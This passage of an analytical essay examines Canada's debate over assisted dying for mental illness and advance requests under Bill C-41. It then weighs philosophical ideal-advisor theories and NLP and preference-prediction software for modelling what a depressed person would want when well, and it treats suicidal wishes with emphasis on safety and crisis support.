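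Two estimates of how many people would qualify may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. Kim estimated that Canada would have 2,500 to 5,000 psychiatric requests a year and that about half would be approved, which is roughly 1,250 to 2,500 approvals. Claire Gamache, a psychiatrist who supports access, expected that only "a tiny percentage" of the 3% of Canadians with severe mental disorders would be eligible. Canada has about 41 million people, so that 3% is over 1.2 million, and even one in a thousand of them would be more than 1,200 people.

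### Telling a request from a symptom

Under the Canadian Psychiatric Association's guidance, doctors cannot assess a person for MAID during an acute suicidal crisis. She needs help with the crisis first. Outside a crisis, the assessor must decide whether the request is a reaction to distressing circumstances, a symptom of the illness or a reasoned wish arising from suffering.

Supporters of psychiatric assisted dying consider assessing capacity difficult but familiar work. Sisco van Veen, a Dutch psychiatrist, told the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying that his colleagues use the standard capacity criteria. Other witnesses pointed out that Canadian doctors already assess whether people with mental disorders can refuse life-saving treatment. Gupta asked why suicidal thoughts are a reason to exclude everyone whose only illness is mental, when a person who also has a physical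 illness may qualify despite having been suicidal.

Opponents doubt that anyone can reliably distinguish suicidality from a request for medical assistance in dying (MAID). Sonu Gaind, a psychiatrist, argued that loneliness, poverty and similar kinds of suffering lie behind both suicide and many MAID requests from people who are not dying, so their presence can't be used to tell the two apart. Van Os found it incoherent for psychiatrists to prevent suicide in one patient and assist it in another whose suffering is the same.

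Van Os's objection is weaker than it looks, because two people who suffer equally can differ in how well they understand their prospects and how long they have wished to die. Gaind's objection is harder to answer. A waiting period can rule out a passing crisis, but a wish that is a symptom of a four-year depression can last all four years. The standard capacity tests mostly miss the kind of hopelessness that stops a person from taking recovery seriously. Even a wish that persists after better pain treatment, company or a different therapy could be either a symptom or a considered view.

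### Advance requests in the same bill

Bill C-41 would also let some people request an assisted death long before they receive it. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Breaking down Bill C-41*, explain that this applies to conditions likely to cause an irreversible loss of the capacity to consent, such as dementia, and that Huntington's disease or brain cancer could also qualify. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease could describe the circumstances in which she would want to die, and doctors could act on her request once she could no longer decide. Each province would first have to pass a law permitting this.

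The bill would let a person's earlier self decide for her later self with dementia, while refusing assisted dying to someone who can decide now if her only condition is a mental illness. In the column *Bill C-41*, Falk (2026), a Conservative member of Parliament, objects to combining two such different questions in one bill. Powlowski also wants separate votes on them.

The two rules can be consistent. A person with advanced dementia will not regain her capacity, so nobody can wait and ask her again. A depressed person may recover, and waiting leaves her free to speak for herself later. The bill therefore gives effect to a person's earlier wishes only when she has permanently lost the ability to decide. It does not rest on a general principle that people's wishes when well should prevail.

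This explanation works less well for someone who has been ill for decades. If doctors could identify a depression that will never lift, waiting would not give the patient a better time to decide. The case for the exclusion then depends on doctors being unable to identify such a depression, or on a moral objection to helping these patients die.

Advance requests pose a separate problem when the earlier self dreaded a condition that the later self does not mind. A woman who once thought dementia worse than death may now enjoy her meals and the garden. Quebec allows advance requests, but according to Magennis and Carlson, its law requires doctors to respect signs that the patient is refusing or resisting, which gives the later self a partial veto. Doctors may still judge that a movement is only a reflex, such as flinching at a needle.

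Daniel has a back injury as well as depression, and Bill C-41 covers such cases too. According to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-41* (2026), a mental illness could not count towards any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition. Daniel's injury would have to meet every part by itself, and an assessor would somehow have to separate the suffering it causes from the suffering his depression causes.

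## Modelling a depressed person as they would be when well

A doctor who assesses Daniel's capacity asks whether he can make the decision now. Several philosophers instead define what is good for a person in terms of what she would want if she had better information or were in a better state of mind. Their theories could be a starting point for modelling Mara as she would be when well, but they differ on whether the model should include her depression.

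### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt, who judged suicide by what a person would choose with the best use of information, set out a wider theory of rational desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A desire is rational if it would survive when the person brought the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment; otherwise it is irrational.

Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy, but it leaves out much of what therapists do. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, says Brandt ruled out relying on someone's prestige, using evaluative language, offering rewards or punishments, and inducing feelings such as relaxation. Brandt thought these could bring in other people's values along with the facts. An antidepressant would seem to break the same rule, because it acts on mood without providing any information. The procedure therefore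 corrects Mara's beliefs but leaves her depressed.

For some wishes, vividly recalling the facts is enough. Suppose Mara has stopped wanting to see her friends because two dinners went badly. If she vividly recalled thirty good evenings with them and her wish to stay at home faded, Brandt would call that wish irrational. But if nothing she recalled changed the wish, he would have to call it rational.

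Sennett objects that a desire can pass this test just because facts don't change it. An alcoholic may know full well that drinking lost him his family and his job, and still crave it as much as ever, so his craving passes. Brandt accepted this result for desires that people learn firmly at an early age. Sennett suggests that there could be a third class of desires, neither rational nor irrational, on which facts have no effect. Some wishes in severe depression would fit that class. When no fact changes Mara's hopelessness, Brandt's test counts the wishes it produces as rational, although the persistence of her hopelessness may only show how ill she is.

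Another definition of rational wishes specifies the person's state of mind as well as her information. Luke Muehlhauser and a coauthor who writes as crazy88 quote the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1982 required "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". This seems to exclude a depressive episode, but that depends on showing that depression is worse than the alternative for the choice in question. For example, a cheerful mood is not obviously the best one for reading a loan agreement.

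### Railton's adviser

In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton imagined a version of a person with full information, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults of reasoning. He asked what this ideal version would want the actual person to want if it were about to take her place, as opposed to what it would want for itself.

His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the idealized version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink plain fluids instead, even knowing how little Lonnie would enjoy them.

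The change of question matters because an idealized person has different needs from the actual one. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, someone who wants to see a film should look up the showtimes, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Similarly, a well Mara has no use for an antidepressant but could want the depressed Mara to take one.

Railton also held that fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects. Many other theorists disagree. The LessWrong post *Against Utilitarianism* quotes a passage according to which idealizing theories typically take the idealized response to constitute what is good. On Railton's view, a researcher could learn a lot about Mara's good by finding out what relieves her and what she enjoys, without imagining her well self.

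Railton conceded that idealizing a person by giving her full knowledge could change her psychology so much that her answers would no longer reflect the interests of the person she was. Modelling a depressed person without her depression risks a larger change of this kind than telling a traveler that he is dehydrated.

Coherent extrapolated volition goes further than either theory, because it also adjusts the person's character in the direction she wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, describes what people would want if they knew themselves perfectly and had "better self-control or self-modification ability". Under this wording, the model can give Mara the ability to change her own mood and work out whether she would use it, so it does not have to begin by curing her. Yudkowsky similarly has the procedure check whether the person wants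 each desire included in her volition.

### Disagreement among idealized selves

In 1988, J. David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory on the grounds that the same facts can be represented in many ways, each of which may leave a person with different desires. A doctor can tell Mara that 37 in 100 STAR*D patients reached remission on their first antidepressant, or that 63 did not. Both statements are true, and the doctor can make either one vivid. If Mara would accept the drug after hearing one and refuse it after hearing the other, her "fully informed" wish depends on how the doctor phrases the remission figure.

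Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of the objections Muehlhauser and crazy88 take from him is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of idealized selves who may give conflicting advice. Mara in March and Mara in July could have identical information and still disagree about her job. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one against the other.

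Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest using a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would extrapolate the person from several starting times and let the resulting versions vote and trade. However, the allocation of seats can decide the answer in advance. Suppose Mara is 36, has been depressed for four months, and gets one seat for every month of her adult life. Her depressed versions hold 4 of 216 seats and will lose any straight vote, however good their reasons. Someone who has been depressed throughout adulthood would have no well versions in the parliament.

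Sobel also doubted that one person could fairly compare very different lives. Some lives may have to be lived to be understood, and living one may distort a person's judgment of the next. An idealized self could in theory live each life in turn, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then look back on every life from one particular state of mind. A well Mara might remember her despair but not recover what made it convincing, and a depressed Mara might have the same trouble with her happiness.

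In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replies that the person living a life isn't always its best judge. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that predictable craving to count in his present volition as a reason to give him heroin. An adviser can know how strong an urge would be without adopting it. By this argument, a well Mara could take her hopelessness into account as a fact about the episode without sharing it. However, the depressed Mara could make the same argument about recovery. If she believes her life is bad, she can regard the contentment a drug would bring as another artificial state that shouldn't count. The heroin argument supports whichever self does the extrapolating, so it can't be used to choose between them.

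Connie Rosati raised the problem of authority in a different form. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains that an adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack, and may therefore care about things that she does not. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't gain a reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. If Mara would be thrilled by the thought of a promotion when well, that by itself gives her no reason to apply while she is depressed.

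Rosati's objection is weaker against using the well self than it first seems. She accepts that a person's good is linked to what that person would care about under ordinary good conditions, which include freedom from emotional distress and so exclude a depressive episode. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments are aimed at advisers who know everything, and may not rule out one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Mara when well, with an ordinary knowledge of her own records, would be an adviser of this second kind.

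In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu considers Rosati's further argument that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among her motives. If so, a depressed woman's wish to be well is as much her own as her despair is, and a model built from her current motives already includes a reason to treat the despair.

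### An adviser who looks down on the actual life

Sobel also objects that an idealized self used to a far better existence might judge the actual person's life not worth living. This objection needs particular care when the person is depressed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain that the judgment is mistaken because the idealized self measures how far the life falls below her own, not how good or bad it is in itself.

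Yudkowsky traces the problem to the way people weigh losses. In experiments, a loss typically hurts two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose that, on a scale where zero is neutral, Mara's life is worth 70 when she is well and 30 during the episode. An adviser who measures from 70 sees a loss of 40, which feels like 90 if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Measured from zero, her life during the episode is still good, and she has a fair chance of returning to 70. Yudkowsky thinks a sound procedure has to remove this dependence on the starting point anyway, because the dependence makes preferences inconsistent.

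His reply would not cover someone whose days really are worse than neutral to her. But another comment in the same discussion notes that a better-off self would obviously advise raising the other person to her level. For depression that means treatment, company, practical help and time, though nobody can be sure that these will be enough. Modelling a well Daniel shows that "better off dead" is a poor summary of what an adviser would want, since she would much prefer that he recover, but it does not show that any treatment would make him well.

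### Preferences about preferences

Some people reject the idea that the illness hides a healthy self. In *The Depression Preference*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes mental illness as "an extreme, socially disapproved preference". He answers that the objection that nobody wants to be depressed confuses preferences with meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Caplan argues that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving, but that without the button they still prefer drinking to a peaceful family life. He applies the same reasoning to depression and thinks most depressed people would press a similar button.

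Caplan defends the distinction by arguing that people can change their behavior at once when the stakes rise, which suggests to him that they are choosing it. "Stop drinking or I'll divorce you" is a serious threat, while "stop being diabetic or I'll divorce you" is a silly one, because diabetes takes time to reverse. He also draws the hopeful conclusion that people can reshape their preferences or find better ways to live with them, for instance by putting friendship ahead of achievement.

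The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who began a long public argument with Caplan in 2015, replied that physical illness does not fit the division between preferences and constraints either. A man with flu could go to work if someone paid him enough, but he doesn't stay in bed merely because he has an unusual taste for it. Flu makes working harder and more unpleasant, and depression does the same to getting up, concentrating and seeing people.

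Caplan's test also covers only actions. Mara might go to a party if her sister insisted, but she could not enjoy it on demand. Threatening to leave unless she enjoyed it would be as silly as the threat to the diabetic.

Even if Caplan were right, we could not use his view to decide which self to model. His button would have the same effect as Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wished we were, so a procedure that follows meta-preferences would remove the depression of anyone who wanted to press the button, whether we call depression an illness or a taste. Caplan resists this, writing that "you still are the preferences you really have". That may describe Mara accurately today, but it does not explain why her wish to be rid of her despair should count for less than the despair.

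His best example shows a risk of relying on meta-preferences. He suggests that in the hostile society of 1960, many gay people would have pressed a button to become straight. Their wish would have been real, but it would have come largely from other people's prejudice, and acting on it would have reinforced that prejudice. A wish to change oneself therefore needs checking like any other, for example by asking whether the person would still press the button if nobody looked down on her. Many depressed people probably would still press a button to become well, because the misery hurts even when everyone around them is kind.

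### Five models of Mara

The theories suggest at least five ways to model a depressed person. To compare them, we need to link each of Mara's three statements to a choice. Assume this is her first episode and it began four months ago. Colleagues used to rate her work above average, but her error rate has doubled since the episode began. She says "I am bad at my job" and wants to resign. She says "Nothing will improve" and declines treatment. She also says she wants to stop being a burden and would rather not exist.

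| Model | Resigning | Treatment | Wish not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self with the facts corrected | Probably stays, unless work still seems pointless | Accepts it if she can take the odds seriously | Weakens as far as it rested on false beliefs |
| Her well self choosing for itself | Stays, and applies for promotion | Has no need of it | Wants to live |
| Her well self advising her as she is | Stays, with sick leave or shorter hours | Wants her to start | Wants her safe and helped |
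| Her last well period | Stays, and had hoped for promotion | Had no view, or an outdated one | Wanted to live |
| Only what her states agree on | Makes no permanent decision yet | Seeks relief in a form both accept | Protects her and keeps her future open |

Mara could keep her job under all five models, but for different reasons and on different terms. Her corrected present self has seen her old ratings and knows that her work has slipped only since the spring. She may still want to leave because nothing about the work interests her, and knowing her ratings doesn't change that. Her well self, choosing for itself, wants a promotion that would overwhelm her this month. The adviser takes her present exhaustion into account and prefers sick leave.

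The models differ most on treatment. A healthy Mara would not seek treatment for herself, so doing what she would do leaves the depressed Mara untreated, which defeats the purpose. Modelling Mara as she was when last well is not much better, because she had never had to think about depression. She might have said that she would never take an antidepressant when she had no need of one. This model does at least rest on things she actually said and did. Modelling a well Mara who advises her depressed self addresses the right question, but someone has to infer her advice.

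Of the five selves, only the corrected present self could still wish to die, if part of Mara's wish remained after she learned that her family wanted her there. That would be no reason to act on the wish. Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", and to demand much more certainty before doing something specific than before preventing something a person would regret. He also wanted it to wait rather than guess when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or contradict one another. Mara may well see her wish differently in three months, and death is irreversible.

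Someone who hears Mara say this does not need a model of her well self to help. They can ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide, stay with her, and contact a doctor, a crisis line or emergency services. Keeping her safe means she can still say what she wants later, both while she is depressed and if she recovers.

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky also wrote that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated wishes and otherwise keep acceptable options open. An AI following this advice would rely only on what Mara wants in both states. She has many of the same wishes in both: to do decent work, for her family to be all right and for the misery to stop. Depressed people rate their goals as highly as others do, so this overlap may be larger than it looks.

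The model's weakness is that waiting also does harm, since each month of delay is another month of illness. If Mara refuses every treatment but her well self would accept one, the two disagree, and the model can only recommend offering it again. The adviser would press harder, but somebody would then have to justify preferring the adviser.

#### When depression is lifelong

The models differ much more for a person like the 48-year-old woman who could not remember ever being happy. Her present self is as easy to correct as anyone's. But she has no last well period, unless one goes back to childhood, and nobody should plan a middle-aged woman's life around the wishes she had at ten. If she has only ever known one state, what her states agree on is whatever she wants now, although she may have better and worse weeks to compare.

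Anyone modelling her as she would be when well would have to invent that person. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for uncertainty about what an extrapolated person would want and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. Both would be large in her case. Without depression, she might keep the careful life she has built or leave it, and nothing in her past shows which she would do.

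An adviser needs to invent less, provided that the questions are modest. We can suppose that a happier version of this woman would want her to sleep better and to try a treatment she has not had, without knowing which career that version would choose. If she agrees to try one and it works, people can ask her what she wants instead of imagining what her well self would want, as Kramer could ask Tess.

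### What the evidence would have to show

Except in an emergency, anyone who wants to act on what Mara would want if she were well, rather than on what she says she wants, should have to produce evidence. Five tests seem reasonable, and each guards against a different mistake.

1. A standard that does not depend on mood shows that she is wrong.
2. The evidence concerns her, and not only depressed people in general.
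3. She withdraws the wish after a recovery that lasts.
4. She endorses the replacement when depressed as well as when well.
5. Whoever corrects her pessimism also corrects her well self's optimism.

Mara's error rate and her deadlines would meet the first of these, but a cheerful person's disagreement would not, because it depends on mood as much as Mara's opinion does. *The optics of introspection* (Samanta, 2026) offers a way to tell a negative bias from accurate modesty. A biased person underrates herself in unrelated areas, continues to do so when her surroundings change, and rates herself lower than people from different parts of her life rate her. If Mara marks down her work, her cooking and her kindness alike, while her colleagues, sister and neighbors all disagree, she is probably biased. Samanta's model still needs testing, and it describes lasting tendencies. During an episode,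 several parts of a person's life can get worse together, so a low opinion of all of them may be partly correct.

Evidence about the individual matters because group averages are often misleading about a particular person. In Ganzini's study of elderly patients, most refusals of life-sustaining treatment did not come from the illness but some did, so an assessor who treated them all alike would have misjudged some patients. A person's own history is a better guide, but it is usually short. Suppose that in each of three earlier episodes Mara wanted to resign and was later glad that she had stayed. If we start with no opinion about how often this happens, the chance that she will be glad again is 4 in 5, by a standard formula (one more than the number of successes, divided by two more than the number of trials). That is good evidence, but well short of certainty.

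Her gladness is stronger evidence if it lasts. A patient who feels different four hours after a ketamine infusion may feel different again a week later, and many patients relapse within a year of remission. It would therefore be more informative to ask Mara after one month and again after six than to ask her only once at the end of treatment. She should also have to say what she now thinks she got wrong ("I thought my manager wanted me gone, and she didn't"), not just that her mood has improved ("I feel better about it"). Nobody can apply this test yet in a first episode, which is a reason to postpone permanent decisions.

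The most demanding test is whether the person approves of deferring to her well self both when well and when depressed. A self-binding directive shows only that she approved when well, but depressed people sometimes approve too. Mara might say in the middle of the episode, "Don't let me resign until I'm better, even if I argue." She would then be authorizing her well self while ill, so it would not be overriding her without her consent. If she rejects the idea in both states, the case for replacing her wishes is very weak. If she accepts it only when well, the law on capacity and compulsory treatment still has to settle what others may do, because the model can't.

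#### Correcting the well self too

People with few symptoms tend to expect too many good events, so a model that adopts their outlook replaces one error with another. Suppose company records show that 40% of people in Mara's position win promotion when they apply. She puts her chance at 10% when depressed and 70% when well, so both estimates are off by 30 points. If applying means giving up a secure post, and she would risk that only at better than even odds, she would apply when well and more often than not regret it. If she knew the correct figure, she would not apply in either state.

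Samanta predicts that removing one distortion can expose another that it had hidden. Recovery might, for example, expose an older habit of overconfidence that the depression had suppressed. In that case, a researcher who saw Mara's self-ratings rise after treatment would have to check whether they were now accurate or too high.

Yet some optimism may be useful, as Taylor and Brown argued. Bortolotti (2025), in *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency*, asks whether talking therapies restore rationality or introduce harmless, perhaps beneficial, irrationality. If they introduce irrationality, a patient's recovery does not prove that her beliefs have become more accurate. A well self whose false beliefs were all corrected may also find it harder to stay well.

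Railton's adviser offers a way around this difficulty, because the adviser can know the true odds without Mara having to know them. The adviser can use the 40% figure when deciding whether Mara should risk her post, and still be glad if Mara feels more hopeful than that while preparing for the interview. But the adviser should not treat that hope as evidence about Mara's chances.

### Software that looks for distorted thoughts

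Applying these tests to everything a person says would take a long time, and researchers have tried to automate part of the work. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviews 38 studies in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The software in these studies searches people's writing for errors like those on Beck's list, such as overgeneralization and labeling.

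Disagreement among human judges limits its accuracy. Researchers often use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged passages that really contain a distortion with the share of real distortions that are flagged. In one study that Sage and colleagues cite, which used text messages between patients and therapists, human judges often disagreed, reaching an F1 of 0.63 against one another on whether a message contained any distortion. A trained model did about as well, at 0.62. In another study, including the earlier messages in a conversation raised a model's score from 0.68 to 0.73.

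Naming the type of distortion is harder. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used 2,530 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice. Two human annotators had agreed on these messages only 33.7% of the time. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 label each message five times. At the model's most consistent setting, agreement between its repeated labels was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

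A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In one message, a mother reported that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. When asked for the main distortion, GPT-4 chose personalization, the error of taking undue responsibility, in all ten runs. A related model, GPT-4o, found no distortion in any of its ten runs, so at least one of the models was wrong every time. When Sharma and colleagues asked experts to compare GPT-4's labels with the original human ones, the experts showed no clear preference and often disagreed with one another.

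Much higher scores appear in tests on text that people or models wrote for research:

- Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful* Thoughts?, tried various models and prompting methods on 1,000 short invented thoughts. Most named the right pattern 40% to 60% of the time. One method, which has the model separate facts from opinions and then argue for and against the thought, raised an older model from about 43% to 96%.
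- Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, built a set of 42,000 events with explanations, and trained small models to classify the explanations as, for example, internal or external. These were right about 97% of the time, and the best general models, given three examples, about 92% to 93%.

We can't tell from either figure how well the software would do with Mara's diary. The invented thoughts were meant to illustrate particular patterns, and Sage and colleagues warn that such examples tend to be more obvious than real ones. A language model wrote the explanations in the larger set. Newer models may well do better on real messages, but researchers would still have to score them against labels that experts disagree about.

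Classifying explanations more accurately also wouldn't show which ones are true. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a worker who gets no raise can blame a lack of talent or the company's budget. Software can classify the first explanation as internal and the second as external, but it would need the company's accounts and the worker's record to determine which is true. Zhou and colleagues warn against mechanically replacing gloomy explanations with positive ones when people face real adversity. The software could usefully pick out sentences for a person to check, but a flagged sentence would not by itself pass any of the five tests.

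### Software that predicts what a patient would want

Other researchers want to predict preferences directly, mainly for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. Relatives usually speak for these patients. In a 2006 review of studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that guesses by relatives and other surrogates matched patients' own answers 68% of the time.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people want. It could be useful when nothing else is known, but for Mara it would supply the kind of group evidence that is not enough to overrule her. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model adapted to an individual's writing, such as emails and social media posts, and to records of her past choices.

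A model's predictions about a person with depression would depend on when she wrote the material it was trained on. People who are well seldom write about whether life is worth living, so most of what Mara has written on the subject may come from a four-month depressive episode. If 75 of her 100 messages about it date from the episode, a model trained on all of them will learn mostly from what she wrote while depressed, even though she has been well for nearly all her adult life. The opposite can happen with other subjects. If someone stops answering emails when she is ill, almost everything she has written about her work and friendships will come from periods when she was well. A model trained on the whole archive could therefore predict what Mara would say when depressed on some topics and when well on others, without anyone noticing.

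Developers could reduce this problem by dating every text and matching it with symptom scores from the same week, where these exist. They could then train a separate predictor for each state and test it on unseen choices that Mara made in that state. Any agreement between the two predictors would be some evidence of what her states have in common. Disagreements would show where the states conflict but not how to resolve the conflict, and a higher accuracy score for one predictor would only mean that Mara was easier to predict in that state.

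Even an accurate predictor of Mara when well would mostly model what she chooses for herself at those times, because that is what her emails record. It would have little evidence of what she, when well, would want for herself if she became ill. The best evidence would be something she had written for that purpose, such as a crisis plan like Jessica's.
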